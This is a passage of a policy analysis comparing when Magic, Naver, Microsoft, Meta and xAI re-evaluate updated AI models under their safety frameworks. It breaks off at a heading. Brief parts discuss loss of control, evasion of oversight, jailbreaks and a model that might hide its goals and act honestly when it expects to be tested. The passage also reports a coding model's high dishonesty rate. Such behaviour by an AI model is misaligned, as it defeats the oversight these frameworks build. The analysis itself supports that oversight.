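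The rule suits a young company because it would make little sense for Magic to design elaborate biology tests for a model that struggled with ordinary programming, and employees can check the 50 per cent threshold without argument. Magic's engineers also have to tell the company's leaders and board at once if they see that a model has passed it. But after Magic has added the evaluations to its policy, the rule has no further effect, even if scores rise from 55 to 85 per cent. The rule also depends on coding ability being a good early sign of other dangers, which is plausible for cyberattacks but much less so for biological weapons. It was still part of Magic's policy when METR compared the frameworks in December 2025.

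### Naver: a quarterly review that no longer exists

The South Korean internet company Naver set the shortest evaluation interval of the four companies. Its *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024) set a goal of evaluating frontier AI systems every three months, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. Less advanced systems had no evaluation cycle. The schedule applied only to loss of control. For misuse, Naver used a separate table based on a system's purpose and whether it needed safeguards.

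A sixfold rise in performance makes little sense as a change in test score, since a model that answers 20 per cent of questions correctly can't improve to 120 per cent. Naver therefore suggested training compute as an indicator. Under that reading, a system last evaluated at 10^24 operations would need another evaluation at 6 × 10^24. Compute would have had to grow sixfold within a quarter to bring an evaluation forward, a pace that would multiply it by almost 1,300 in a year. The quarterly schedule would thus have triggered nearly every evaluation.

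Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0*, published on 7 July 2026, contains neither the quarterly review nor the sixfold rule. Naver now assesses services instead of models. It considers whether South Korean law treats a service's field as high-impact, how widely people will use the service and how much harm it could do. A high-impact service in a sensitive field needs an assessment before launch and continued safety evaluations afterwards. A narrow, low-impact service needs suitable safety measures at launch and improvements later. Naver promises ongoing evaluations after launch, using feedback from users, but sets no interval.

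Song Dae-seop, who leads Naver's AI safety policy, explained the company's overhaul of its framework by saying that the challenge had grown from making a single model safe to running services that combine several models and reach tens of millions of people (Lee, 2026, *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*). His concern is reasonable because a shopping agent built from three models can fail in ways that tests of each model would miss, and benchmark scores don't show who will use the agent.

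Naver replaced the quarterly evaluation of its models with service reviews, though it could have kept both. A large gain in a model's general ability no longer triggers an assessment by itself, and the new framework does not list loss of control, the risk that led Naver to create the quarterly schedule. METR's credit to Naver for the timing of its evaluations therefore applies to a rule that is no longer in force.

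### Why screen, and what screening can miss

Regular screening catches gains that build up over several small updates, because each round measures the model's current capabilities. It also takes few enough resources to run on many versions, so a company can save its specialists for the ones that matter. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (December 2026) applies a similar principle to public policy. It calls for outside scrutiny to increase with risk and for governments to require testing before the release of "frontier-defining models". Such a system needs a clear way to identify those models, as Microsoft's own framework does.

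One objection is that benchmarks saturate, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and the test stops distinguishing between them. To avoid this, Microsoft uses only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70 per cent. The rule would exclude AIME 2025, a mathematics contest on which Microsoft's own model MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0 per cent, according to a guide to the company's models by IntuitionLabs. DeepSWE also looks too easy already, since Amazon's Ergo and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored above 70 per cent on it.

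The rule is a good answer to saturation, but whenever Microsoft replaces a test, it loses the direct comparison with earlier results. It could fix this by running the old and new tests side by side for one round, though the framework doesn't require that.

The more serious objection is that general benchmarks may miss a narrow dangerous skill. Further training on virus research could make a model much more useful to someone building a weapon while its spatial reasoning and software engineering stayed the same. The screening would then not trigger the deeper tests designed to detect that skill.

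Microsoft says that general benchmarks are currently the most useful leading indicator, and that it intends to move towards direct tests of dangerous abilities as evaluations mature. It said almost the same thing in February 2025, and its commitment was no firmer a year later. The 2026 framework makes one improvement, which is that Microsoft now identifies the technical obstacles an attacker would have to overcome in each scenario and uses them in screening to rule out some scenarios early.

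An easier fix is available in a template that METR has published for companies whose models are well behind the frontier. The template combines a limit on general capability with benchmarks for specific hazards. Under it, companies can't use tests that take little effort to clear models specially trained on chemical or biological data. Microsoft could add these checks to its screening without waiting for better evaluations.

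### How Microsoft has handled its own models

Microsoft AI, the division that builds the company's MAI models, describes MAI-Thinking-1 as a "frontier-class model in its tier" on its product page. The *MAI-thinking-1 model card* gives neither a screening result nor a risk classification, and refers readers to a technical paper for the safety evaluations. The missing classification does not in itself break Microsoft's commitment to publish one, because a model is classified only if it goes on to a deeper assessment.

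Microsoft may not have had to screen this model. IntuitionLabs reports that it uses 35 billion parameters at a time and that Microsoft trained it on 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Using the common rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, training would have taken about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. That is below the EU's threshold of 10^25 and far below California's 10^26. The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, which would have to add nearly 60% more compute to reach the EU threshold.

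Under the 2025 version, the model would have needed screening if Microsoft was optimizing it for frontier capabilities or expected it to have them. Microsoft's marketing suggests it was optimizing for them, although "in its tier" is an important qualification. Even if screened, the model might not have needed a deeper assessment. It scored 52.8 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, behind Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

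The problem of narrow skills is sharper with a newer model, MAI Cyber 2 Flash. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (17 November 2026) reports that it beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on CyberGymE2E, a cybersecurity benchmark, at less than 2 per cent of the cost per task. Microsoft sells the model for defence, and one benchmark doesn't show that it could attack well-protected systems as Astra can. But the comparison is a strong reason to test it directly for offensive use. Cybersecurity is not among the six abilities that Microsoft screens, and the framework doesn't require Microsoft to screen the model at all if it falls below the legal compute thresholds and the fine-tuning rule doesn't apply.

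## Meta: new or substantially modified models, with smaller changes presumed to keep their rating

Meta's current framework, unlike Microsoft's, can cover a model with one narrow dangerous skill and little training compute, because a likely gain in a single area of risk is enough to bring a model under it. Meta adopted this rule in April 2026. Its first framework compared models with the best in the world, as Microsoft's did at the time.

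### The framework of February 2025

Meta (2025) defined the scope of its Frontier AI Framework inconsistently. The introduction applied the framework to forthcoming models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models, as in the Seoul definition, but the appendix included only models that "exceed" them. A Meta model that only matched the most advanced models was therefore in scope under the introduction but not under the appendix.

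The difference could have mattered within two months, when Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. The model was "widely panned as a dud" (Fortune, 2026). That reception doesn't measure its capabilities, but few people would have said that it exceeded the most advanced models. By the appendix's wording, Meta could have released it without assessing it under the framework.

Meta had no clear rule for reassessing updated models. Its tests all took place before release. It first tested an early checkpoint, a version saved partway through training, then ran deeper tests if the results warranted them. It "typically" repeated evaluations near the end of training. Meta could have argued that the word "forthcoming" excluded models already in use, although each fine-tuned version was arguably a forthcoming model too. The closest it came to a reassessment rule was saying that it "may choose to reevaluate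 certain models" after revising the framework.

### Which models version 2 covers

Version 2 of Meta's framework, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, is dated 7 April 2026. It defines frontier AI as a "new or substantially modified" general-purpose model that Meta is developing for deployment and that meets either a capability or a compute test.

A model meets the capability test if it is "reasonably likely" to be more capable than "our existing models or the most advanced models" in any of three areas: chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, modify or shut down an AI system. The natural reading of "or" is that either comparison is enough, so a model that trails its competitors could still meet the test by being more capable than Meta's existing models.

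A model also meets the capability test if it is likely to be at least as advanced as one that Meta has already found could substantially contribute to a catastrophe without safeguards. Meta made that finding about Muse Spark in April 2026, for chemical and biological risks. Any new model that is probably at least as advanced as Muse Spark is therefore now in scope, even if it is small and adds nothing to what Meta already offers.

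Meta's compute threshold is 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model that used 9 × 10^25 operations in its main training run and 2 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning would reach the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26. Unlike Microsoft, Meta makes clear that successive runs add up, but only "material modifications" count, so the total might leave out a series of very small runs.

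Meta doesn't define "substantially modified". A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations stays above the compute threshold after every minor correction, so only the requirement of a substantial modification keeps each corrected version from counting as a separate frontier model.

### When Meta owes a report

Most of the triggers in version 2 concern preparedness reports, in which Meta publishes its risk assessment of a model, the test results, the safeguards and its reasons for deploying the model. Meta presents the reports as evidence that it is meeting its own standards, and promises to say in them where its evaluations fell short.

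| Event | Baseline | What Meta promises |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a frontier model trained from scratch | None needed | New report |
| Release of a significant update that used substantially more compute | Total compute of the last version with a published report | New report |
| Release of a significant update that has crossed a relevant risk threshold | The threshold | New report |
| Release with significant changes that materially increase capabilities in a risk area | Not stated | New report |
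| Any other time Meta considers appropriate | None | New report |
| Test on a small share of users, if the model is likely to be more capable in a risk area | Earlier tests of this kind, or releases | Preliminary assessment |
| Change in circumstances that materially alters the earlier risk assessment | The earlier assessment | Updated report |

Meta's baseline for compute is well chosen because it captures the combined effect of small updates. Suppose Meta publishes a report on a version trained with 10^26 operations and then releases three updates, each of which adds 2 × 10^25. The third update adds only 14 per cent to the version just before it, but Meta has to use the total increase over the version in the report, which is 60 per cent. Meta gives no number for a "substantial" increase, so it is unclear whether 60 per cent would qualify.

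Under Meta's rule on capabilities, connecting an old model to a code runner may require a report even if the underlying model is unchanged. Amazon left this question open. Meta's list of changes that may require a report includes code execution, agent scaffolding, automated research and biological analysis, as well as new kinds of input or output such as speech, vision and robot control. But the change must be "significant" and the gain in capability material, and Meta doesn't name the version from which it measures the gain.

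Meta introduces its list of circumstances with the words "as appropriate". The same sentence promises a report for "each closed or open Frontier AI release", so the list probably illustrates a firm promise. But "as appropriate" could also mean that Meta may skip a report. The deadline is also loose, because a report is due "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", which allows Meta to publish it after people have started using the model.

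Meta has a separate rule for limited product tests, the common practice of trying a new version on a small percentage of users before releasing it to everyone. If the new version is reasonably likely to be more capable in a risk area than earlier ones, Meta must first carry out a preliminary assessment. If the assessment shows materially higher risk than before, Meta must add sufficient safeguards before the test. The rule sets no minimum gain, so it applies to every step in a series of small improvements, as long as Meta expects each step to increase capability. Meta doesn't say what a preliminary assessment contains. It promises to publish the findings only in the report on the eventual release, so outsiders may never see them if Meta abandons the version after the test.

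Meta's rule for updating an existing report is the broadest, because it can apply even when the model has not changed. Meta's examples are a major incident involving the model and a move from closed deployment to open weights. A powerful new jailbreak or the removal of a content filter should also count, if Meta relied on the model's refusals or on that filter when it judged the risk acceptable. Amazon's update clause covers neither a new jailbreak nor the removal of a filter. But Meta's rule is circular in the same way as a capability trigger, and it does not set a time for reassessing the risk.

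### When Meta must evaluate a model

Meta's framework states its testing duties separately from its duty to publish. Version 2 keeps the rule METR credited, under which test results during development trigger further evaluations. Meta still only "typically" repeats evaluations near the end of training.

Meta's firmest duty is to assess residual risk (the risk that remains once safeguards are in place) before deployment. Meta defines deployment to include use by its own staff and access for a few vetted outsiders, though neither requires a preparedness report. It says some of its requirements don't apply to every type of deployment, but it doesn't list all the exceptions.

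The wording is weaker after deployment. Meta "may" re-evaluate safeguards periodically. It promises to assess the risk of catastrophe from internal use "regularly", without specifying an interval, and to give the authorities summaries as appropriate. No fixed schedule requires Meta to reassess a model already in public use. The twelve-month limit in version 2 applies only to updating the framework itself.

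An update to a released model can therefore lead to new tests in two ways. If the update is a substantial modification and the resulting model meets the scope test, Meta assesses it as a frontier model before deployment. If the update requires a new report, Meta needs evaluation results to include. Neither case guarantees a full assessment, because Meta has no fixed set of tests and chooses them based on the model's capabilities and the latest research. After any other update, the model keeps its existing rating.

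### How a modified model keeps its rating

Meta rates each frontier model on its risk before safeguards. A model is rated high if deploying it could substantially contribute to one of the catastrophic scenarios in the framework. It is rated critical if continued development alone could do so, or if the model would uniquely enable a scenario and safeguards can't contain the risk. Other models are rated "moderate or lower". Meta may deploy a high-rated model only after safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower.

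Section 3.3.1 of the framework covers "non-material" modifications, including fine-tuning, scaffolding and new tools. These "are presumed to inherit the same risk threshold as the underlying model", and they need safeguards at least equivalent to that model's. Unusually, Meta expressly applies the presumption to modifications that increase capabilities in the risk areas. Amazon's researchers drew a similar inference about Nova Act, but Meta has made it a rule.

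If "non-material" describes the effect of a modification, this is consistent with the rule that new tools and scaffolding can require a report. On that reading, a large gain in a dangerous ability requires a new report, and a small gain leaves the rating unchanged.

But "non-material" could also describe the size of the modification. On that reading, a model that learned a great deal about viruses from a short fine-tuning run would keep its old rating. Meta might not have to write a report either, because the change would not be "significant". The framework supports both readings, since "materially" refers to an increase in capabilities in the report rule, while "material modifications" in the compute test more naturally refers to the amount of training. The reading based on effect is better, because a rating is supposed to describe what a model could help someone do, but Meta should specify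 this in the text.

Meta doesn't say who decides whether a modification is material. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the ratings, and the director is responsible for carrying out risk assessments and preparedness reports, so they presumably make this decision too. In practice, an engineer who adds a tool has to realize that a decision is needed. Meta's mandatory risk review for new launches may catch some cases. Meta doesn't require a test, a written reason or a public notice when someone classes a change as non-material. It also doesn't require anyone to look for evidence that should overturn the presumption.

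Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* notes that the system behind its assistant, Meta AI, may receive frequent updates, and a full assessment of each would be impractical. Presuming that smaller changes keep a model's rating avoids this problem. It also protects the public when the original rating is high, because a team can't drop the safeguards by fine-tuning the model and renaming it.

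The presumption is most dangerous for a model just below a rating boundary, because a small gain could change its rating. It also leaves unclear which version is the baseline after several modifications. If the "underlying model" is the version just before the latest change, rather than the last one Meta assessed, small changes could add up to a large one while the model keeps its first rating.

### The cybersecurity test and its provisional rating

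Meta's cybersecurity rules show more precisely how one test leads to another. Testers begin with simple challenges, such as breaking into a single vulnerable machine or solving a puzzle from a past hacking competition. They measure pass@10, the chance that the model succeeds at least once in ten independent attempts. A model can score well without being reliable. If it has a 13 per cent chance of solving a challenge on each attempt, it has about a 75 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten (1 − 0.87^10 ≈ 0.75).

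A model that scores below 75 per cent in every category of simple challenge gets a rating of moderate or lower, and the cyber assessment for network attacks and software flaws can stop there. If it reaches 75 per cent in any category, Meta moves on to complex challenges. These may require the model to move through a network of several machines with standard defences, or to find and exploit serious flaws in a large body of real software. Until those tests are complete, Meta provisionally rates the model high and holds back deployment.

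The provisional rating is a sound rule because a delay can't give the model a lower rating. It is the opposite of the presumption in section 3.3.1. Suppose a model scores 70 per cent in its best category and Meta then gives it better tools. The model is provisionally rated high if Meta tests the new version and it scores 78 per cent, but it stays at moderate if Meta classes the tools as non-material and doesn't test it.

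How Meta tests a model also depends on how it plans to deploy it. For internal use, Meta tests the base model. If outside developers will use the model through an API, which lets their software call it, testers add tools and scaffolding. If Meta plans to release the weights, testers also fine-tune the model, since users could do the same. A change in how Meta offers a model can therefore make an earlier result too weak to rely on.

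Meta words the escalation rule inconsistently. In one place, it proceeds to complex challenges if a model "achieves below established thresholds" on the simple ones. Taken literally, this means weak models get more testing and strong ones don't. Other items in the same list give the opposite rule, so "below" is either a mistake or a clumsy reference to thresholds listed further down. In another passage, Meta proceeds when a model performs at least as well as human experts, which is a different threshold from 75 per cent within ten attempts.

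The standard for a final rating of high has a similar problem. Meta says the rating depends on "reliable and consistent success" at realistic challenges, but in one of its examples the model only has to complete one attack on a corporate-scale network within ten attempts, without setting off an alarm. One success in ten attempts is worrying, but it isn't reliable or consistent.

Muse Spark scored 79.0 per cent within ten attempts on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges, but it completed none of the ten multi-machine attacks in the harder tests, and Meta rated its cyber risk moderate. Meta also uses a two-stage test for loss of control. One trigger for deeper testing is the ability to complete software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more. For chemical and biological risks, Meta gives no single score that triggers the next stage.

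### Judging a model by outcomes and by its peers

Meta starts with the catastrophes it wants to prevent, such as an attack with a known biological weapon by people of low or moderate skill. It works out scenarios that could lead to each one, identifies the abilities a model would need in order to contribute, and tests for those. Meta argued in 2025 that this avoids treating an ability as dangerous merely because a model has it. The outcomes worth preventing also stay much the same as the technology develops and models' abilities change. When a model is updated, Meta can therefore concentrate on gains that make one of the scenarios more likely.

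The other part of the method is a reference class, a group of comparable models from Meta and other developers. Meta chooses the group based on a planned model's expected abilities, uses and compute. If the model does better than the others in the group during development, that is an early sign that it needs more tests. Under version 2, Meta also evaluates the comparison models and publishes the results, so outsiders can judge the new model against them.

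Under this approach, the list of outcomes also helps determine which model changes require a new report. To be included, an outcome must be plausible, catastrophic, impossible with existing means, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Version 2 leaves radiological and nuclear weapons for further research, on the grounds that access to materials is a bigger obstacle to nuclear weapons than expertise. If an update made a Meta model as helpful in planning a radiological attack as Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite is, the gain would fall outside the three risk areas and would not by itself require a new report.

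Outsiders also can't check how close a model is to enabling a scenario. Meta publishes only examples of the abilities each scenario requires and withholds the details, partly for security. This is sensible for biological weapons, but it means only Meta can judge whether an update has added a missing ability.

Comparing a model with others also has a weakness that Microsoft's old definition had, because the whole group can become more dangerous together. This was a serious problem for the 2025 framework, which covered only outcomes that nobody could bring about with "existing tools and resources", a phrase that could include a competitor's AI. Once a rival's model made an attack possible, the framework might no longer have covered that attack. A critical rating also required that Meta's model "uniquely enable" a scenario, so a model that only matched a dangerous rival could avoid that rating.

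Version 2 largely fixes both problems. Meta now asks whether people could bring about the outcome without general-purpose AI, and it rates a model high if the model could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, even if other models could do the same. Comparisons with existing models still need care. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) describes gains on two biology tests, one of them from 55.7 to 60.9 per cent, as within the range expected for existing frontier models. This comparison puts the gains in context but doesn't show that they are safe. In this case it didn't lower the rating, because Meta kept the model without safeguards at high.

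### Meta's releases in 2026

Meta has so far been more careful than the narrowest reading of its rules requires. It carried out preliminary assessments before trying early versions of Muse Spark on a small share of users. It released the model on 8 April and referred to a report that day, but the full report is dated 28 April. In June it published a separate report on Muse Spark Contemplating, which has several agents work on a problem together. Meta reran only some of the tests and assumed that the new system was no better at hacking than Muse Spark, partly because users could reach it only through a chat window without the necessary tools. The new system in effect inherited Muse Spark's cyber rating. In July, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* called the next version "a significant upgrade". Outside developers gained access through an API and could connect the model to their own tools.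 According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), the model's Cybench score within ten attempts rose to 97.0 per cent, and it completed one of the ten multi-machine attacks, once in twenty attempts. Meta could no longer rule out a high cyber rating before safeguards, but judged the remaining risk moderate or lower. In October, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced two versions of Muse Wonder as "our most capable models", a description that should bring them within the scope test and require a report. On 9 November, Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) introduced Muse Ember as the "smallest and most efficient model". A machine-written news brief, DoNews' *Meta发布最小最高效AI模型Muse Ember* (2026), reports that Ember's risk was below the high threshold under a "Meta SI" safety framework. That name matches neither version of Meta's framework, so Meta may have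 revised or renamed it since July, when it was still using version 2.

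## xAI, Cohere, NVIDIA and others: optional triggers or none stated

xAI, which makes the Grok models, has published four versions of its framework, and none clearly requires it to retest an updated model. Meta, by contrast, has to decide whether an update is significant. xAI's latest version lists four events that might call for new tests, but says only that xAI "may" run them. Cohere and NVIDIA name no such events, and several signatories of the Seoul commitments have no framework.

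### The draft and the two frameworks of 2025

xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)*, from February 2025, covered only future models "not currently in development". That left out more than it might seem. In a data disclosure attached to a later framework, xAI dated the start of Grok 4's training to about September 2024, so Grok 4 was already in development when xAI wrote the draft. Of the models in that disclosure, only Grok 4.1 began training after February 2025, and by the time it came out xAI had replaced the draft.

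For the models it did cover, xAI wrote that it would "intend to evaluate" them on a set of benchmarks before public deployment, which is firmer than "may" but weaker than "will". In the draft's strongest sentence, xAI considered safeguards adequate "only if" scores stayed within stated thresholds, but it had not yet set any. The table listed "X%", with examples such as 15 per cent on a test of practical virology and 30 per cent on the Cybench hacking challenges. Grok 4 later scored 55 and 43 per cent on those tests without safeguards, so it would have failed if the examples had become limits on what a model can do. But they may have been limits on what a model reveals with its safeguards on, in which case these scores don't show whether Grok 4 would have passed. The draft had no rule for updates.

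xAI promised a new version within three months and took six. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August, also applied to existing models. It set two conditions for deployment:

- The model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.
- The model lies less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers under pressure with what it states in a neutral setting.

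xAI can't know whether a model meets these conditions without testing it, so they imply an assessment before release. They may also imply something about updates, because xAI wrote of "maintaining" rates below the limits. Suppose a model answers 3 per cent of the restricted questions at launch and a fine-tuned version answers 7 per cent. The new version no longer meets the condition, but nothing in the framework obliges xAI to measure it. xAI also described its thresholds and procedures as ones it "may utilize". Its only "will" about later models concerned hacking: it "will continue to re-assess" the risk of misuse "in future releases". This is a release trigger for a single risk, and "releases" could mean new models or every update.

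xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) replaced that document in December. It kept both conditions and the sentence about hacking, and added "pre-deployment reviews" of benchmark results and safeguards. For internal use, xAI wrote that "we review" risks such as evasion of oversight before "extensive rollout". The present tense describes a practice, and outsiders can reasonably hold xAI to it, though it is less clearly a promise than "will".

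The December text also listed changed circumstances, the launch of major new capabilities, and incidents as reasons to revise the framework, but not as reasons to test a model. xAI could respond to a new capability by revising the framework without reassessing the model that had it. Under both 2025 frameworks, xAI could also release a model that did badly on a benchmark if it expected the benefits to outweigh the risks.

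### June 2026: one "will" and four "mays"

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) took effect on 30 June 2026 and introduced the company's first calendar trigger. xAI "will" carry out a full assessment of its frontier models at least once a year. This is a substantial exercise. xAI identifies the risks, gathers outside evidence, tests the model, works out how harm could come about, estimates its probability and severity, and decides whether the risk is acceptable.

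It is unclear whether xAI assesses each model yearly or runs one yearly assessment covering all the models it offers at the time. xAI released at least seven Grok models between July 2025 and August 2026, so in either case a model could be released and become obsolete before its yearly assessment was due.

Between full assessments, xAI "may" run smaller evaluations to find out whether it needs more safeguards or an updated report. The trigger points "may include" four events. Because both statements say "may", xAI can skip the evaluations or leave an event off the list. The wording closely follows the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which xAI cites.

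The release of an updated model is the broadest of the four events because an update of any size counts, from a spelling fix to a large gain in hacking skill. A serious incident is easier to recognize, but xAI promises to investigate incidents whether or not it tests the model again.

Another event is a use or integration that materially increases risk. This could cover xAI connecting a model to more tools or more of the X platform without changing its weights. Amazon's wording leaves it unclear whether such a case counts. Like a capability trigger, this one is circular, because xAI has to judge the model's risk to know whether the trigger has been met.

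The last event is xAI having reason to believe that the basis for accepting a model's risks "has materially changed". A new jailbreak, a weakened filter or a mistake in the original tests could all qualify. Making reassessment optional is harder to defend here than for any other event, because xAI would already have grounds to doubt its conclusion that the risks were acceptable. After a trivial update, by contrast, a company might sensibly skip tests.

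### What an updated Grok model would need

xAI is much firmer in another passage of the June framework, where it writes that its evaluations come before "wider deployment" and "are a precondition for release of our models for public use". It also promises to proceed with a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. These statements are hard to reconcile with treating tests of an updated model as optional.

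Suppose xAI fully assesses a Grok model in January and releases it. In the spring it trains the model further on software work, and in May it wants to release the updated version. The framework's requirements for this second release can be read in at least three ways.

| Reading | What the precondition covers | What xAI owes before the May release |
|---|---|---|
| New models only | The first public release of a new model | Nothing; smaller tests are optional, and the next full assessment is due by January |
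| Every release | Any version new to the public | An evaluation of the May version and a decision that its risks are acceptable |
| Standing decision | Any version, but an earlier decision can carry over | A judgment that the January decision still holds, with or without new tests |

The "new models only" reading gives "may" its ordinary meaning, but the precondition applies to "our models", without the word "new". Under this reading, whether xAI had to evaluate a release would also depend on whether it called the release a new model or an update. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) calls Grok 4.1 "a new model" and, a few lines later, "an update to Grok 4 and Grok 3".

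Requiring an evaluation for every release fits the precondition's wording best and would protect the public most. But it seems to make the first optional event pointless, since xAI would have to evaluate every updated model anyway. One solution is to read the smaller evaluation as satisfying the precondition for an update. xAI could then choose how deeply to test the May version, but could not release it untested.

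The "standing decision" reading gives every passage a purpose and is probably the closest to what xAI meant. On this reading, xAI needs a valid decision that the risks are acceptable, and smaller tests are one way to check that an old decision still applies. The last event is also less optional than it looks, because xAI promises "appropriate measures" to keep risks acceptable. But another assessment is only one of the measures it "may" choose. It could instead limit some features to trusted customers, or offer different features to consumers and businesses.

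The weakness of this reading is that nobody outside xAI could tell whether anyone had made the judgment. xAI promises to document its assessment results, but not to publish them. Adding the phrase "including updated models" would settle whether the precondition applies.

The phrase "wider deployment" leaves a smaller gap, because xAI could try an updated model on a limited group before evaluating it, without the preliminary assessment that Meta's rule can require.

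### Grok 4 and the releases that followed

Nolan (2025) reported on 17 July 2025, in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, that xAI had launched Grok 4 without a system card, the safety testing report that other leading laboratories usually publish. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, the same day as the new framework and more than a month after the launch. It covers resistance to abuse, worrying tendencies such as deception, and abilities that could be used for harm.

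xAI may have run the tests before July even though the card came late, but the public had no way to know. No xAI framework required either the tests or the card, because Grok 4 fell outside the February draft. Only the Seoul commitments, which xAI had signed, called for an assessment before the launch.

xAI's practice has improved since then. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), from September, reuses the Grok 4 refusal test and judges the overall risk low. For Grok 4.1 in November, xAI reported testing before deployment that was "largely similar" to Grok 4's. The catalogue entry for Microsoft's *Grok 4.3* refers readers to an xAI card for that model, and xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* includes tests of jailbreaks, weapons requests and honesty. On its website, in xAI's *Trust & Safety*, the company states that it publishes detailed cards for each of its frontier models. That is a broader claim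 than anything in the framework, which does not mention model cards.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, shows what such an assessment contains. xAI ran tests during training, gave outside testers an early version, and reported most results for the version it finally deployed. Without safeguards, the model's Cybench score rose from Grok 4's 43 per cent to 53 per cent. Its score on a test of reading scientific figures from biology papers rose from 29 to 66 per cent. The comparison with Grok 4, not the more recent Grok 4.1, is a good choice of baseline because it captures the gains from both steps. The framework doesn't require it.

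But the card has gaps that matter for updates. Users can run Grok 4.20 as a single agent or as several working together, but xAI measured dangerous capabilities only for the single agent, so the published scores may understate what the multi-agent version can do. The December framework also required the model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. xAI doesn't give the rate, reporting only that its filter blocks "almost all" direct requests for restricted knowledge. On hacking, xAI argues that the model doesn't substantially increase risk because it doesn't exceed the current frontier. This reasoning has the same flaw as Microsoft's old definition.

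xAI also wrote the card after Grok 4.20 was already available to the public. *AI Safety Lessons from xAI Grok 4.20 Factuality Push*, an article from the certification company AI CERTS, dates the model's release to developers to 10 March, four weeks before the card, and describes weekly point releases. The source is weak, but if it is right, several versions may have reached users before the card appeared, and others would have followed the version that xAI tested.

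xAI, which now also trades as SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.6 after the June framework took effect. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), dated 12 August, describes it as the company's most capable model to date. The model extends Grok 4.5 with a longer period of further training, so it could count as either an update or a new model. xAI tested it for hacking, biological and chemical knowledge, jailbreaks and honesty, which is more than the framework would require for an update under the "new models only" reading.

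The card's introduction doesn't mention the framework, however, and says the card's main purpose is to show where the model is most useful. Five days later xAI corrected its results on four tests, including MASK and a hacking benchmark. xAI first offered Grok 4.6 mainly to developers and office users, and planned to bring it to its website, mobile apps and X later. If that move materially raised the risk, it would be one of the events after which xAI "may" test again. It might also count as "wider deployment", which would make evaluation compulsory.

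### Why a company might want the choice

Rules tied to a specific AI test become outdated quickly because the tests do. xAI made MASK a condition of deployment in August 2025, and a year later it was reporting results on a version called "MASK-Rectified". On a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge, Grok 4.20 scores 91 per cent, compared with a human baseline of 61 per cent. Almost every strong model would now meet a trigger based on that test.

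Fixed rules can also waste effort. If xAI issues a point release every week, assessing each one would mean about fifty full assessments a year, mostly of models that had barely changed.

Discretion also has the benefit of encouraging broader triggers, because a company that must act on every trigger has a reason to write narrow ones. xAI's list is broad partly because it is optional, and it covers incidents and new integrations that Amazon's firmer clause may miss. An employee who wanted to retest a model could cite the list in support.

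These are good arguments against requiring a full assessment after every update, but they are much weaker against requiring a small one, since xAI already runs automated benchmarks for its named releases. xAI could promise that it "will" screen each updated model and "may" go further, which would keep most of the flexibility and give outsiders a commitment to check. It could also change "may" to "will" for the last event alone, where the case for doing nothing is weakest.

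### The critics

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety work of AI companies, criticized xAI's August 2025 framework soon after it appeared. He argued that MASK has little bearing on catastrophic loss of control because it measures whether a model lies when its instructions pressure it to. He saw a greater danger in a model that hides its own goals and behaves honestly because it expects to be tested. He also thought the limit of one half on lying was far too high, particularly as evasions and refusals don't count as lies. He further objected that xAI seemed to have no plan to prevent misuse by detecting and responding to new jailbreaks after release.

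His most telling example came a week after the framework, when xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9 per cent on MASK. The framework's limit was 50 per cent, with no exception for coding models. In the model card, xAI reasoned that the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant. Those may be sensible reasons to think the risk was low, but the framework didn't allow xAI to set the limit aside for those reasons, unless xAI was relying on the clause about benefits outweighing risks.

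The June 2026 framework addresses some of this criticism. xAI now describes monitoring after release, including of public forums and social media, and says that a change in its basis for accepting risk may trigger a new assessment. But it has dropped both numerical conditions. Although the old limits were poor, Stein-Perlman could show that xAI had missed one. xAI now applies "risk tiers" and safety margins but does not publish where they are set, so a similar breach would be much harder to detect.

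The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which a panel of seven experts graded nine companies, gave xAI an F overall and a D for its framework. The panel found no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a deployment decision, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". The case of Grok Code Fast 1 supports this finding. The index, published in July, assessed the August 2025 framework, although xAI had replaced it before the 3 June evidence cutoff. The December version kept the same thresholds, so its grade would probably have been similar. xAI's June promise to proceed only if risks are acceptable does supply the missing connection on paper.

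The Future of Life Institute's panel also faulted xAI for reporting no data on automated AI research as a danger, and that complaint still stands. The June framework leaves this danger out of its four main risk areas, and the Grok 4.6 card presents its tests of research and development skills as evidence of usefulness. An update that made Grok much better at building AI systems would therefore not clearly trigger a new risk assessment.

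xAI doesn't appear to have answered either critic directly. It was not among the five companies that returned the institute's survey.

### Cohere and NVIDIA

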